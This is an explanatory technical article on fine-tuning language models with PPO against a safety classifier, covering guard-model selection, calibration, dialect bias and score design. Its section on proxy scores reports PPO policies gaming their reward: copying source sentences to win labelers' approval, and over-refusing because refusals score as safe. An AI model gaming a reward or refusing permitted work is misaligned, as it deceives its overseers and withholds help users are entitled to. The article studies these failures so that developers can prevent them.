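# Fine-tuning language and vision-language models with PPO against a learned safety classifier

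## What the method does and what it needs

A language model trained on web text can reproduce the threats, insults and dangerous instructions in that text. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a narrower goal, can make such output rarer. Here, the model writes answers to a set of prompts, and a second model, already trained to recognise harmful text, scores each answer for safety. The algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The same procedure applies to vision-language models, which take both images and text as input and produce text.

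PPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards for its own output, so nobody has to write example answers for it to imitate. It requires a starting model, a set of prompts, a classifier and enough memory to run several networks at once.

### The training loop and its four networks

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples one. In reinforcement learning, a system that picks its actions from such probabilities is called a policy, so the model being trained is the policy. A response sampled from it during training is called a rollout. In each round of training, the policy generates rollouts for a batch of prompts, the classifier scores them, and PPO updates the policy's weights. The next round uses new rollouts from the updated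 policy.

Four networks take part. TRL, a widely used open-source training library from the company Hugging Face, takes each of them as a separate argument, as Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documents:

| Network | Job | Weights during training | Name in TRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Change | `model` |
| Reference model | Supplies the original probabilities, to measure how far the policy has moved | Stay fixed | `ref_model` |
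| Value model | Predicts, from a partial response, the reward still to come | Change | `value_model` |
| Safety classifier | Scores the finished response | Stay fixed | `reward_model` |

The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. It is there because the score alone is a poor guide to good text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

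$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the score, $\pi$ the policy and $\rho$ the reference model. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalized. Without this penalty, a PPO run that rewarded positive sentiment ended up producing strings of repeated words such as "easily easily easily".

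The same paper gives the exact policy that would maximise this reward: $\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) \propto \rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. This is the original model with its responses reweighted by score. Suppose the score is the log odds of being safe, and the original model is equally likely to write two answers, which the classifier gives a 90% and a 50% chance of being safe. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy writes the first answer nine times as often as the second; with $\beta = 0.5$, 81 times as often. If the original model would essentially never write an answer, the tuned model won't either, however well the answer would score, so the starting model matters a good deal. In practice, Ziegler and colleagues still measured a significant gap between their PPO policies and the estimated optimum after two million rollouts, though longer training largely closed it.

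The classifier gives a single score to a response that may be hundreds of tokens long, so PPO uses a value model to help estimate which tokens contributed to that score. The value model predicts the future reward at each point in the response. PPO uses these predictions to calculate each token's advantage, which measures how much better or worse the result was than expected. It then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while its clipped objective limits each update. The value model learns from the rewards the responses actually received.

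### Why reinforcement learning is necessary

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which traces an error back through every calculation that led to it and works out how each weight should change. The classifier is itself a neural network, so if the policy's output were continuous, like pixel brightness, a developer could attach the classifier to that output and trace the score back into the policy instead of using PPO.

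Sampling breaks that chain because the classifier reads sampled tokens, not the policy's probabilities. A tiny change in the weights either leaves a sampled token the same or swaps it for another, so the classifier's score provides no gradient to follow. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, faced this problem when they trained a text generator against a classifier that told real text from generated text. They also noted that such a classifier can judge only a complete sequence. They treated the generator as a reinforcement-learning policy and used Monte Carlo search, which samples possible completions of an unfinished text, to pass the final judgement back to earlier tokens. PPO's value model does a similar job with a learned prediction.

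Reinforcement learning gets round the break with an identity that underlies all policy-gradient methods, PPO included:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The left side is the direction in which the policy's weights $\theta$ should move to raise the average reward. The reward appears on the right only as a number that multiplies the gradient of the policy's log probability, so no gradient has to pass back through the classifier. The classifier can have a different vocabulary from the policy, or run on another company's server, as long as it returns a score.

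PPO's updates are noisy because a batch of sampled responses gives only a rough estimate of the average over all possible responses. *GRADE* (Nel, 2026) identifies this high variance as PPO's main weakness and backpropagates the reward instead. It replaces the hard draw of a token with the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, a smooth approximation that gradients can pass through. Backpropagating the reward is therefore possible, but it requires a differentiable classifier and enough memory to backpropagate through both networks, whereas PPO needs only the classifier's score.

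### From simulated robots to toxic comments

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed PPO at OpenAI and, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested it on simulated robots and Atari games rather than language models. They wanted to take several optimisation steps on each batch of experience, which in earlier policy-gradient methods often led to destructively large updates. On seven robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, PPO's clipped objective averaged 0.82 at its best setting. The same objective without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39. The policies in that comparison had two hidden layers of 64 units each.

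Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied PPO to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Their main experiments learned the reward from human preferences, but in their first test they trained a small classifier to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews and used its log odds as the reward. The method described here is the same, except that the classifier tells safe from unsafe outputs.

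In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Faal and Schmitt (2022) fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with rewards from a toxicity classifier, which was trained on online comments that human raters had marked for toxicity. They used PPO's clipped objective, but instead of a value model, their baseline was the reward for the response the policy gives when it always picks the most probable token. To test the result, they sampled 20 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. After training, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 70% to 4% for toxic prompts and from 23% to 0.5% for non-toxic prompts.

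Those effects are large, but they were measured with Perspective API, another automatic toxicity classifier. Both Perspective and the comment dataset used to train the reward classifier come from Google, so the two classifiers may well share blind spots. Fluency mostly held up, except on prompts about religion, where perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, rose from 71 to 95.

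### PPO in current software

By 2026 PPO was no longer the default choice. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), which announced the library's first stable version on 31 March, lists five kinds of trainer as stable: supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling, DPO, RLOO and GRPO. DPO learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. RLOO and GRPO still sample and score responses, but they drop the value model and compare each response with others to the same prompt. Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation marks PPO as experimental, and according to the library's package page, experimental features "may change or be removed in any release without notice".

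That label has more to do with maintenance than with how well the method works. Hugging Face promotes a method when enough people use it to justify maintaining it, and usage has shifted to other methods. By the company's account, DPO first made reward models look optional, and GRPO then brought sampling back for tasks like mathematics and code, where a program can often check the answer. No such program exists for safety in general, so training still needs a learned scorer, whichever algorithm updates the model, even though that component is what made PPO's architecture look dated.

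PPO itself is still available, and Hugging Face's comparison of training libraries also lists it for OpenRLHF, veRL, OAT and torchtune. There are fewer options for vision-language models. The comparison lists image support in TRL for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, and in veRL for its PPO trainer. A project that builds on TRL's PPO code should at least pin the version it uses.

### Classifiers, reward models and judges

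TRL's argument for the scoring network is called `reward_model`, and the literature uses that term loosely. Three different things can fill the slot.

A safety classifier learns from labels on single texts. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential example from Meta. An in-house team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses as safe or unsafe under six categories of harm, such as sexual content and criminal planning. The researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model on these labels to output "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token. The probability of that token is the score. In principle, the score has a fixed meaning, because it estimates whether a text breaks a written policy.

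A preference reward model learns from comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four continuations of a passage and asked for the best one, because early trials found that people struggled to give consistent absolute ratings. They fitted $r$ so that the chosen continuation $y_b$ would have a high probability under

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

Adding the same constant to all four values leaves this fraction unchanged. The output therefore ranks answers to one prompt but has no natural zero. An answer with a high value may still be harmful, only less so than the others.

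An LLM judge is a general language model that receives criteria in a prompt and returns a verdict, without training on labels for the task. The criteria are easy to change because they are in the prompt. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses such verdicts as rewards for open-ended writing and reasoning. It also traces how much each token contributed to the verdict and uses this to give each token its own reward.

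These categories overlap. Llama Guard reads its list of harm categories as part of its input, and Inan and colleagues report success with policies absent from its training data, which is how one would use a judge. For PPO, the important difference is whether the score is based on labels, comparisons or instructions, because each introduces its own errors.

### The score is a proxy

PPO raises the score the classifier gives the policy's answers, which is only an estimate of what developers want. Training makes the policy safer where the classifier is right. The method's central difficulty is that when the classifier passes a harmful answer, training makes that answer more likely, and nothing in the training loop detects the mistake.

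Ziegler and colleagues used PPO to train two policies to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone. One policy learned from a classifier of Amazon product reviews, the other from a reward model built on 5,000 human comparisons. Human labelers preferred the second policy's output in 77% of cases. The review classifier was a weak guide to positive tone in fiction, even though both tasks are called sentiment. The comparison somewhat favours the second policy, since labelers from the same company supplied its training data and judged the results.

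Human feedback can mislead too. In the same paper, PPO policies trained on 60,000 comparisons of summaries learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source. They did so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, yet labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. The researchers suspected that labelers had used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

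Both false alarms and misses by a safety classifier do damage. Faal and Schmitt point out that toxicity classifiers often flag harmless text that mentions Muslims, Jews or Black people, and a policy trained on such scores learns to avoid those subjects. They tried to counter this by training their classifier to recognise mentions of identity groups as well as toxicity. Most safety classifiers also do not measure whether an answer is useful. A refusal counts as safe on nearly any prompt, so training on the safety score alone encourages over-refusal.

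PPO trains a model to maximise its reward even when the reward is wrong, as an accident at OpenAI showed. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, a coding error flipped the sign of the reward, but the model was still trained to stay close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only such text, fluently, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after the run had finished. A safety project can make the same error by using the classifier's probability of "unsafe" as the reward.

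Freezing the classifier also risks inaccurate scores, because PPO steadily changes the text being scored, and the classifier's accuracy is known, if at all, only for text like its training data. Llama Guard was trained on responses from one of Meta's own models, with fewer than a hundred labelled under suicide and self-harm. Ziegler and colleagues expected this drift, so in their summarisation runs they kept collecting human judgements of the policy's new output and retrained the reward model 19 times. This was hard to debug and lowered the quality of the labels. They recommended a compromise that also suits a safety classifier, which is to keep the scorer fixed for a whole run, label a sample of the new policy's output, and retrain the scorer before the next run.

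## Choosing the classifier and testing it before training

Once PPO starts, the classifier's mistakes become part of the training signal, so a developer needs to find them beforehand. The usual candidate is a guard model, a safety classifier built from a language model. Published benchmarks can help a developer shortlist guards but aren't enough to choose one, because they test guards on other models' responses and against other people's harm policies (the rules for what counts as harmful).

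### What the classifier reads

Some classifiers, including Faal and Schmitt's toxicity classifier, score only the response. That is usually enough to detect insults, but a response such as "Yes, mix them in equal parts" may be dangerous or just cooking advice, depending on the question.

Most guard models therefore read the prompt as well as the reply. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard on two tasks, judging the user's message and judging the model's reply, and the wording of the instructions determines which one it performs. PPO requires the reply task. With the wrong instructions, the classifier scores the prompt, which the policy cannot change.

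Even with the right instruction, an unsafe prompt can bias the classifier's verdict on the response. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) replaced responses with a single space, which cannot be harmful, and had three versions of Llama Guard classify them. Llama Guard 3 gave these blank responses an average 63% probability of being safe when the prompt was safe, and 16% when it was unsafe. If an unsafe prompt lowered the score of every response to it by the same amount, PPO would mostly cancel the effect, since the value model would learn to predict the lower score. It is a bigger problem if a refusal and a harmful answer to the same prompt get nearly equal scores, because the policy then has little to learn from.

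*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the prompt influences a guard's verdict on the response because of how guards are trained. Training optimizes a guard only to predict one verdict token, so the guard can learn any shortcut that predicts that token, including relying on words in the prompt. The paper's own guard compares how well the response's words fit the label "safe" with how well they fit "unsafe", and the prompt influences its verdicts less.

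The prompt template matters too, because published scores apply only to the published template. Llama Guard's template has a task description, a list of harm categories, the conversation and an output format, in that order. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a guard can do very badly on unfamiliar input. It reports F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful items that the guard flags). The smallest Qwen3Guard model scored 86 out of 100 on BeaverTails, a set of ordinary chat responses, but only 10 on logs of AI agents using tools. A misplaced tag in the template is a much smaller change than the switch from chat responses to agent logs.

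The classifier's length limit is easy to overlook. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard on sequences of 4,096 tokens, which have to hold the instructions, the prompt and the response. If the scoring code cuts off the end of a long response, the policy isn't penalized for harmful text there. The simplest fix is to cap rollouts so that the whole response fits. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the developer also has to decide whether the classifier should read that reasoning.

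### Which harms count

A policy learns to avoid only what the classifier penalises. Llama Guard's original six categories include violence, weapons and drugs but not privacy or copyright, so a response that reveals someone's home address may pass. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists eight categories for responses, including privacy, copyright and false claims about political matters.

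The details within a category also matter. Under Llama Guard's guidelines, if a user expresses an intent to self-harm, any reply without links to health resources is inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive". PPO would train the policy to add the links. A developer may want that, but should know about it before training.

Some newer guards let the operator change the rules. *SingGuard* (2026) describes one whose harm policy an operator can narrow, extend or replace at inference time, and a table in *TRACE* (2026) lists YuFeng-XGuard as accepting custom categories and Qwen3Guard as not accepting them. Writing new rules into the input of a guard with a fixed policy is risky. Pham and colleagues tested guards on PolicyGuardBench, which measures how well models judge by rules supplied from outside. Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 60, and the smallest Qwen3Guard scored 4. PolicyGuard-4B, a model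 built for such rules, scored 88.

Guards and benchmarks also differ in how they define harm. The Qwen Team found that WildGuard, a guard from the Allen Institute for AI, matched the labels of the Aegis benchmark well but flagged far too much on OpenAI's moderation dataset. A low score can therefore reflect a different harm policy rather than poor classification. The disagreement was smaller for responses than for prompts, which suits PPO because the classifier scores responses during training.

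Qwen3Guard has a third label, "Controversial", for disputed cases between "Safe" and "Unsafe". Strict mode treats these cases as unsafe, and loose mode treats them as safe. To create the label, the Qwen Team trained pairs of models on different ratios of safe to unsafe examples and marked the cases where the two models in a pair gave different labels. "Controversial" therefore marks cases where a model's output depends on its training mix, and these may not be the cases people disagree about.

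### How current guard models compare

The Qwen Team compared its guard models with earlier ones at classifying responses. The figures below are F1 scores out of 100, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode. The English average covers seven benchmarks, including those in the SafeRLHF and reasoning columns. The last two columns come from PolyGuard-Response, a multilingual benchmark.

| Guard model | English average | SafeRLHF | Reasoning text | PolyGuard, English | PolyGuard, Arabic |
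|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 70.7 | 45.2 | 72.0 | 69.7 | 62.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 67.5 | 42.5 | 59.3 | 66.4 | 46.8 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 65.9 | 52.6 | 68.0 | 53.9 | 50.1 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 78.1 | 57.6 | 77.9 | 76.9 | 63.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 79.9 | 64.2 | 71.4 | 74.5 | 44.4 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 74.0 | 63.3 | 81.1 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 81.6 | 66.6 | 83.6 | 75.7 | 75.8 |
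| Qwen3Guard 4B | 83.6 | 69.8 | 84.0 | 79.3 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 83.6 | 70.5 | 84.0 | 78.4 | 77.2 |

Larger safety classifiers are not reliably better. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard beats much larger competing models on the English average, and the 8B version does no better than the 4B. A small classifier is useful because PPO already keeps three other networks in memory.

These are the developer's own results, and the published averages slightly overstate Qwen3Guard's performance because they use the better mode on each benchmark. A training run normally has to use one setting for every response. The 8B model's published average for responses is 83.9, close to the 83.6 it scores in strict mode. For prompts, the published average is 90.0, but using either mode throughout gives about 86, just below PolyGuard-Qwen's 87.0.

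Language can matter more than the choice between two guards that work well in English. WildGuard falls from 74.5 in English to 44.4 in Arabic, so a policy trained against it in Arabic would receive far less reliable scores. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard-Qwen perform almost equally well in both languages, but not on a harder test.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested guards in eleven languages on hateful statements without slurs or explicit insults and on harmless statements that resemble hate, all written or validated by native-speaking experts. Qwen3Guard 8B missed 9% of the implicit hate in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters. PolyGuard-Qwen missed 1%, 16% and 40%, but flagged more than half of the harmless statements in every language. These guards normally judge conversations with a chatbot, and the researchers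 gave them single statements as user prompts, so the rates may differ for a policy's responses. Still, a guard that scores similarly across languages on one multilingual benchmark may protect users less well in some languages than in others.

### Why most flags can be wrong

F1 scores depend on how many harmful items a benchmark contains. Safety benchmarks often contain a lot. A policy that is getting safer produces fewer and fewer, which changes what a flag means, even if the classifier stays equally good at recognising both kinds of response. The precision of its flags is

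$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times h}{\text{recall} \times h + \text{FPR} \times (1-h)}$$

where $h$ is the share of responses that are harmful and FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses that the classifier flags.

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and 200 of every 1,000 responses are harmful early in training. The classifier flags 180 of them, along with 40 of the 800 harmless responses, so 82% of its flags are correct. If only 10 in 1,000 responses are harmful later in training, it flags nine of those and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones. Only 15% of its flags are then correct, and most penalties fall on harmless responses. For even half the flags to be correct at that stage, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009.

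Measured error rates can be worse than those in the example. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as moderators on seven benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Google's Gemma-2-9B, which had the best F1 of the five models in the main ranking, missed 7.5% of harmful items but flagged 27% of harmless ones. At those rates, if 1% of responses were harmful, about 3% of its flags would be correct. Dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms in the same tests, though several missed more harm outside the categories they were built for.

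False alarms cluster around particular words and subjects, so their effect does not average out. If they were random, they would mostly add noise, which larger batches reduce. The prompts also affect $h$, which stays higher for longer when many training prompts still draw harmful answers.

### Checking calibration

PPO can use the classifier's probability as well as its yes-or-no label, so it matters whether the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the responses to which the classifier assigns an 80% probability of harm should be harmful.

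The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester takes $N$ labelled responses, sorts them into $M$ bins by the classifier's confidence in its own verdict, and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of responses in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share of the bin's verdicts that are correct, and $\text{conf}$ is their average confidence. If all verdicts fell into one bin, with an average confidence of 97% and an accuracy of 85%, the ECE would be 12%. A plot of accuracy against confidence, called a reliability diagram, also shows whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident.

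Liu and colleagues found that guard models tend to be overconfident. Across four response benchmarks, average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 11% for the best of nine guards to 28% for the worst, with Llama Guard 3 at 24%. Newer guards are better calibrated on familiar text. For the smallest Qwen3Guard, Pham and colleagues measured an ECE of 2% to 9% on four sets of chat responses, but 40% to 49% on agent logs and on tasks with outside rules.

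A classifier with a low ECE can still be a poor one. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in Hu's main ranking but missed 54% of harmful items. It makes sense to compute ECE separately for harmful and harmless items, because the two can differ widely. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged nearly everything, had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones.

The standard fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw outputs (its logits) by a constant $T$ fitted to labelled data. With two labels, this changes the classifier's confidence but not its verdicts or its ranking of responses. Hu fitted $T$ on half of the benchmark items, and on the other half it cut the ECE of six general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Liu and colleagues fitted $T$ on one small benchmark and applied it to others. Llama Guard 3's average ECE on responses fell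 only from 24% to 22%, and that of MD-Judge, the best-calibrated guard, rose. The two experiments used different models, but $T$ probably works best when it is fitted on text like the text the classifier will score.

A classifier also becomes miscalibrated as harmful responses become rarer. Suppose it was calibrated on data that was half harmful, so the prior odds of harm were 1 to 1, and it gives a response a 90% chance of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of responses are now harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and the corrected odds for that response are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. This correction assumes that the distribution of responses within each class, harmful and harmless, hasn't changed, but PPO changes both.

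### Testing on the policy's own responses

A safety classifier that works well on one model's responses may work badly on another's. Liu and colleagues grouped responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training) by the model that generated them. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 60 on responses from Llama 2 and 91 on those from Starling. WildGuard, which was trained on data from a wider mix of models, varied less, from 80 to 95. Some of the variation may be due to how many harmful responses each model produced, since F1 falls when harmful responses are scarce.

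Training data helps explain such gaps. Safety-tuned models rarely write unsafe answers, so the Qwen Team generated unsafe answers for Qwen3Guard with base models, which have had no safety tuning. Other Qwen models then assigned most of the labels by vote. A policy that starts from a safety-tuned chat model may fail less blatantly, for example by giving a warning and then the dangerous instructions. If the policy also comes from the Qwen family, it and the classifier may share blind spots.

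The best test set is therefore a sample of the starting policy's own responses to the training prompts, labelled by people. A purely random sample is an inefficient way to find misses. If 1% of 10,000 responses were harmful, the classifier from the base-rate example would pass 9,415 responses, only ten of them harmful, so checking 1,000 of the passed responses would turn up about one miss. It is better to estimate the false-positive rate from a random sample, and recall from a second set of responses to prompts likely to produce harmful answers.

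A small sample also leaves the false-alarm rate uncertain. Five false alarms among 100 harmless responses are compatible with a true rate from 2% to 11%. With 50 among 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 4% to 6.5%.

### Dialect and identity

Researchers knew well before guard models existed that classifiers raise more false alarms for some groups of speakers than for others. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, traced the problem to training data. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often marked it as toxic, and much real abuse mentions the minorities it targets. Classifiers trained on this data learned to treat the dialect and the names of those groups as signs of toxicity.

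They also used those labels to detoxify GPT-2 with four methods, none of them PPO. PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes, raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Stronger steering widened the gap. With GeDi, which uses a second language model to steer the first, perplexity on African American English went from about three times that on white-aligned English to almost 400 times.

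To counter this bias, Faal and Schmitt built their reward classifier as one shared network with six tasks: toxicity, its subtypes, and mentions of gender, religion, race and sexual orientation.

Larger and newer classifiers still have the problem:

- *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, found that they relied heavily on identity terms. They flagged too much counter-speech, dialect and reclaimed language, and missed hate that used coded terms instead of naming a group.
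- Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested guards on 300 posts containing slurs, which members of the targeted communities had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use. It normally judges requests to a chatbot, so free-standing posts are a hard case for it. Across all the systems, agreement with the community's labels was worst for language reclaimed by Black speakers.
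- In the tests by Sabadin and colleagues, Qwen3Guard 8B flagged 26% of the harmless English look-alikes and the 0.6B version 41%. Counting "Controversial" as unsafe raised the smaller model's rate to between 78% and 85% in ten of the eleven languages.
- Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, studied text filters for image generators, using prompts that a language model had rewritten in five English dialects. One open-source filter flagged 16% of harmless prompts in standard English and 44% in Chicano English. OpenAI's moderation service erred the other way and caught slightly fewer harmful prompts in African American and Jamaican English.

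Kim and colleagues also added enough random typos to make the text differ from standard English about as much as each dialect did, by one numerical measure. The filters reacted differently to the typos than to the dialects, so unfamiliar spelling alone does not explain the bias. Retraining one filter on equal amounts of each dialect removed the gap.

Rewriting the rules helped less. When Chance and Chang changed the instructions for ShieldGemma, Google's safety classifier, to allow reclaimed language, its violation probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The change therefore reduced false alarms but increased the risk of missing real abuse.

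None of these recent audits trained a policy against the classifier, so they do not measure how much of the bias PPO would pass on to the policy. The older GPT-2 results give good reason to expect that it would pass on some. The easiest check is to score pairs of harmless responses that differ only in dialect or in the group they mention, and look for a consistent gap in the scores.

### A checklist before training

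- Write down which harms the policy should avoid, and compare the list with the classifier's categories. Test a few clear examples of each.
- Run the scoring code on a public benchmark and reproduce the classifier's published result. A large gap usually points to a wrong template or task instruction.
- Confirm that a plainly safe answer receives a higher reward than a plainly harmful one, which catches a flipped sign.
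- Score a blank response and a polite refusal after harmful prompts. Both should pass easily.
- Put a harmful passage at the start, middle and end of a response of the maximum length, and check that the classifier catches it each time.
- Have people label the starting policy's own responses, with about 1,000 harmless ones and a separate set rich in harmful ones. Do this for each language that matters.
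- Report recall and the false-positive rate with their uncertainty, then calculate precision for the share of harmful responses expected at the start and at the end of training.
- Draw a reliability diagram for harmful and harmless responses separately. If the reward will use probabilities, fit a temperature on part of the labelled data and test it on the rest.
- Compare scores on matched pairs that differ only in dialect or identity group.
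- Record the exact classifier version, template and mode, and keep some labelled data and a second classifier out of training for the final evaluation.
- Decide when to label a fresh sample, because every result on this list describes the policy before PPO changes it.

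## Turning the classifier's output into a score

A classifier with two labels produces two raw outputs for each response, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe", and converts them into $p$, the probability that the response is safe. PPO needs one number per response. A developer can use $p$ itself, its logarithm, its log odds (the logit), or only the verdict, 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. The first three rank any set of responses in the same order, but each form spaces the scores differently. Under a KL penalty, the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their order.

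Suppose a user asks about a dangerous subject, and the reference model has only three possible responses. The classifier assigns the helpful answer a slightly lower probability of being safe than the refusal, which is plausible because a helpful answer has to discuss the subject.

| Response | Reference probability | $p$ | $\log p$ | Logit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.91 | −3.89 | 0 |
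| Safe, helpful answer | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.11 | 2.20 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0.20 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.60 | 1 |

### Four forms of the score

The forms differ most when the classifier is nearly certain about a response. The last two columns show how much a response's score rises when its probability of being safe increases slightly, first near 1 and then near 0.

| Score | Range | Gain from 0.99 to 0.999 | Gain from 0.001 to 0.01 |
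|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 0 to 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| $\log p$ | No lower limit; at most 0 | 0.009 | 2.30 |
| Logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | No limit either way | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Verdict | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier's probability lies between 0 and 1, so responses it classifies with near certainty all score close to one of those limits. This protects training from extreme scores, but improving an appalling answer to a merely bad one barely raises the reward.

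The score $\log p$ behaves like the probability when $p$ is near 1 and like the logit when $p$ is near 0. It levels off for responses that are almost certainly safe, but it has no lower limit, so a single confidently flagged response can dominate a batch. A developer can set a floor, such as −10, which hardly changes the result.

The logit is unbounded, and raising the classifier's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the score as much as raising it from 0.01 to about 0.09. Developers have still used it, including Ziegler and colleagues in their sentiment test and Meta for Llama 2.

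The verdict gives the same score to all responses on the same side of its threshold. If all the rollouts for a prompt pass, the policy learns nothing about safety from them. The threshold therefore strongly affects what the policy learns. The helpful answer above passes at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.95, where only the refusal gets a point. Switching a guard such as Qwen3Guard from loose to strict mode moves that threshold.

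The scale of the score also affects how much difference any added term makes. Hugging Face recommends subtracting a fixed penalty from the scores of responses that don't end properly, and its example commands set this penalty to 1. That is modest if the score is a logit, but it equals the full range of a probability. With probabilities as scores, an unfinished refusal with $p = 0.99$ would score −0.01, below a finished harmful answer with $p = 0.02$.

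Rounding can also spoil a score. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, the values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so 0.999 rounds to 1 and its logit becomes infinite. Calculating $\log p$ or the logit directly from the classifier's raw outputs, in 32-bit precision, is safer.

### The policy that a score aims for

The earlier formula for the ideal policy makes it possible to compare the four forms without training anything. Its derivation is short. For a prompt $x$, write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model and $r$ for the score. PPO tries to maximise the average score less the KL penalty:

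$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Taking $\beta$ outside the sum and moving the score inside the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

The numerator is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Let $Z(x)$ be its sum over all responses, and divide by it:

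$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) uses the same rearrangement, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof with the constant $Z$ written out.

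For any two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, the constant cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,a)-r(x,b))/\beta}$$

Scores matter only through their differences, which are divided by $\beta$. Adding 10 to every score therefore has no effect, but multiplying every score by 10 is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by 10. Interpreting a value of $\beta$ requires knowing which form of score was used with it.

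Without the KL penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to whatever scores highest. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. In the example, a policy trained on $p$, $\log p$ or the logit alone would always refuse. With the verdict alone, any mixture of help and refusal would score equally well.

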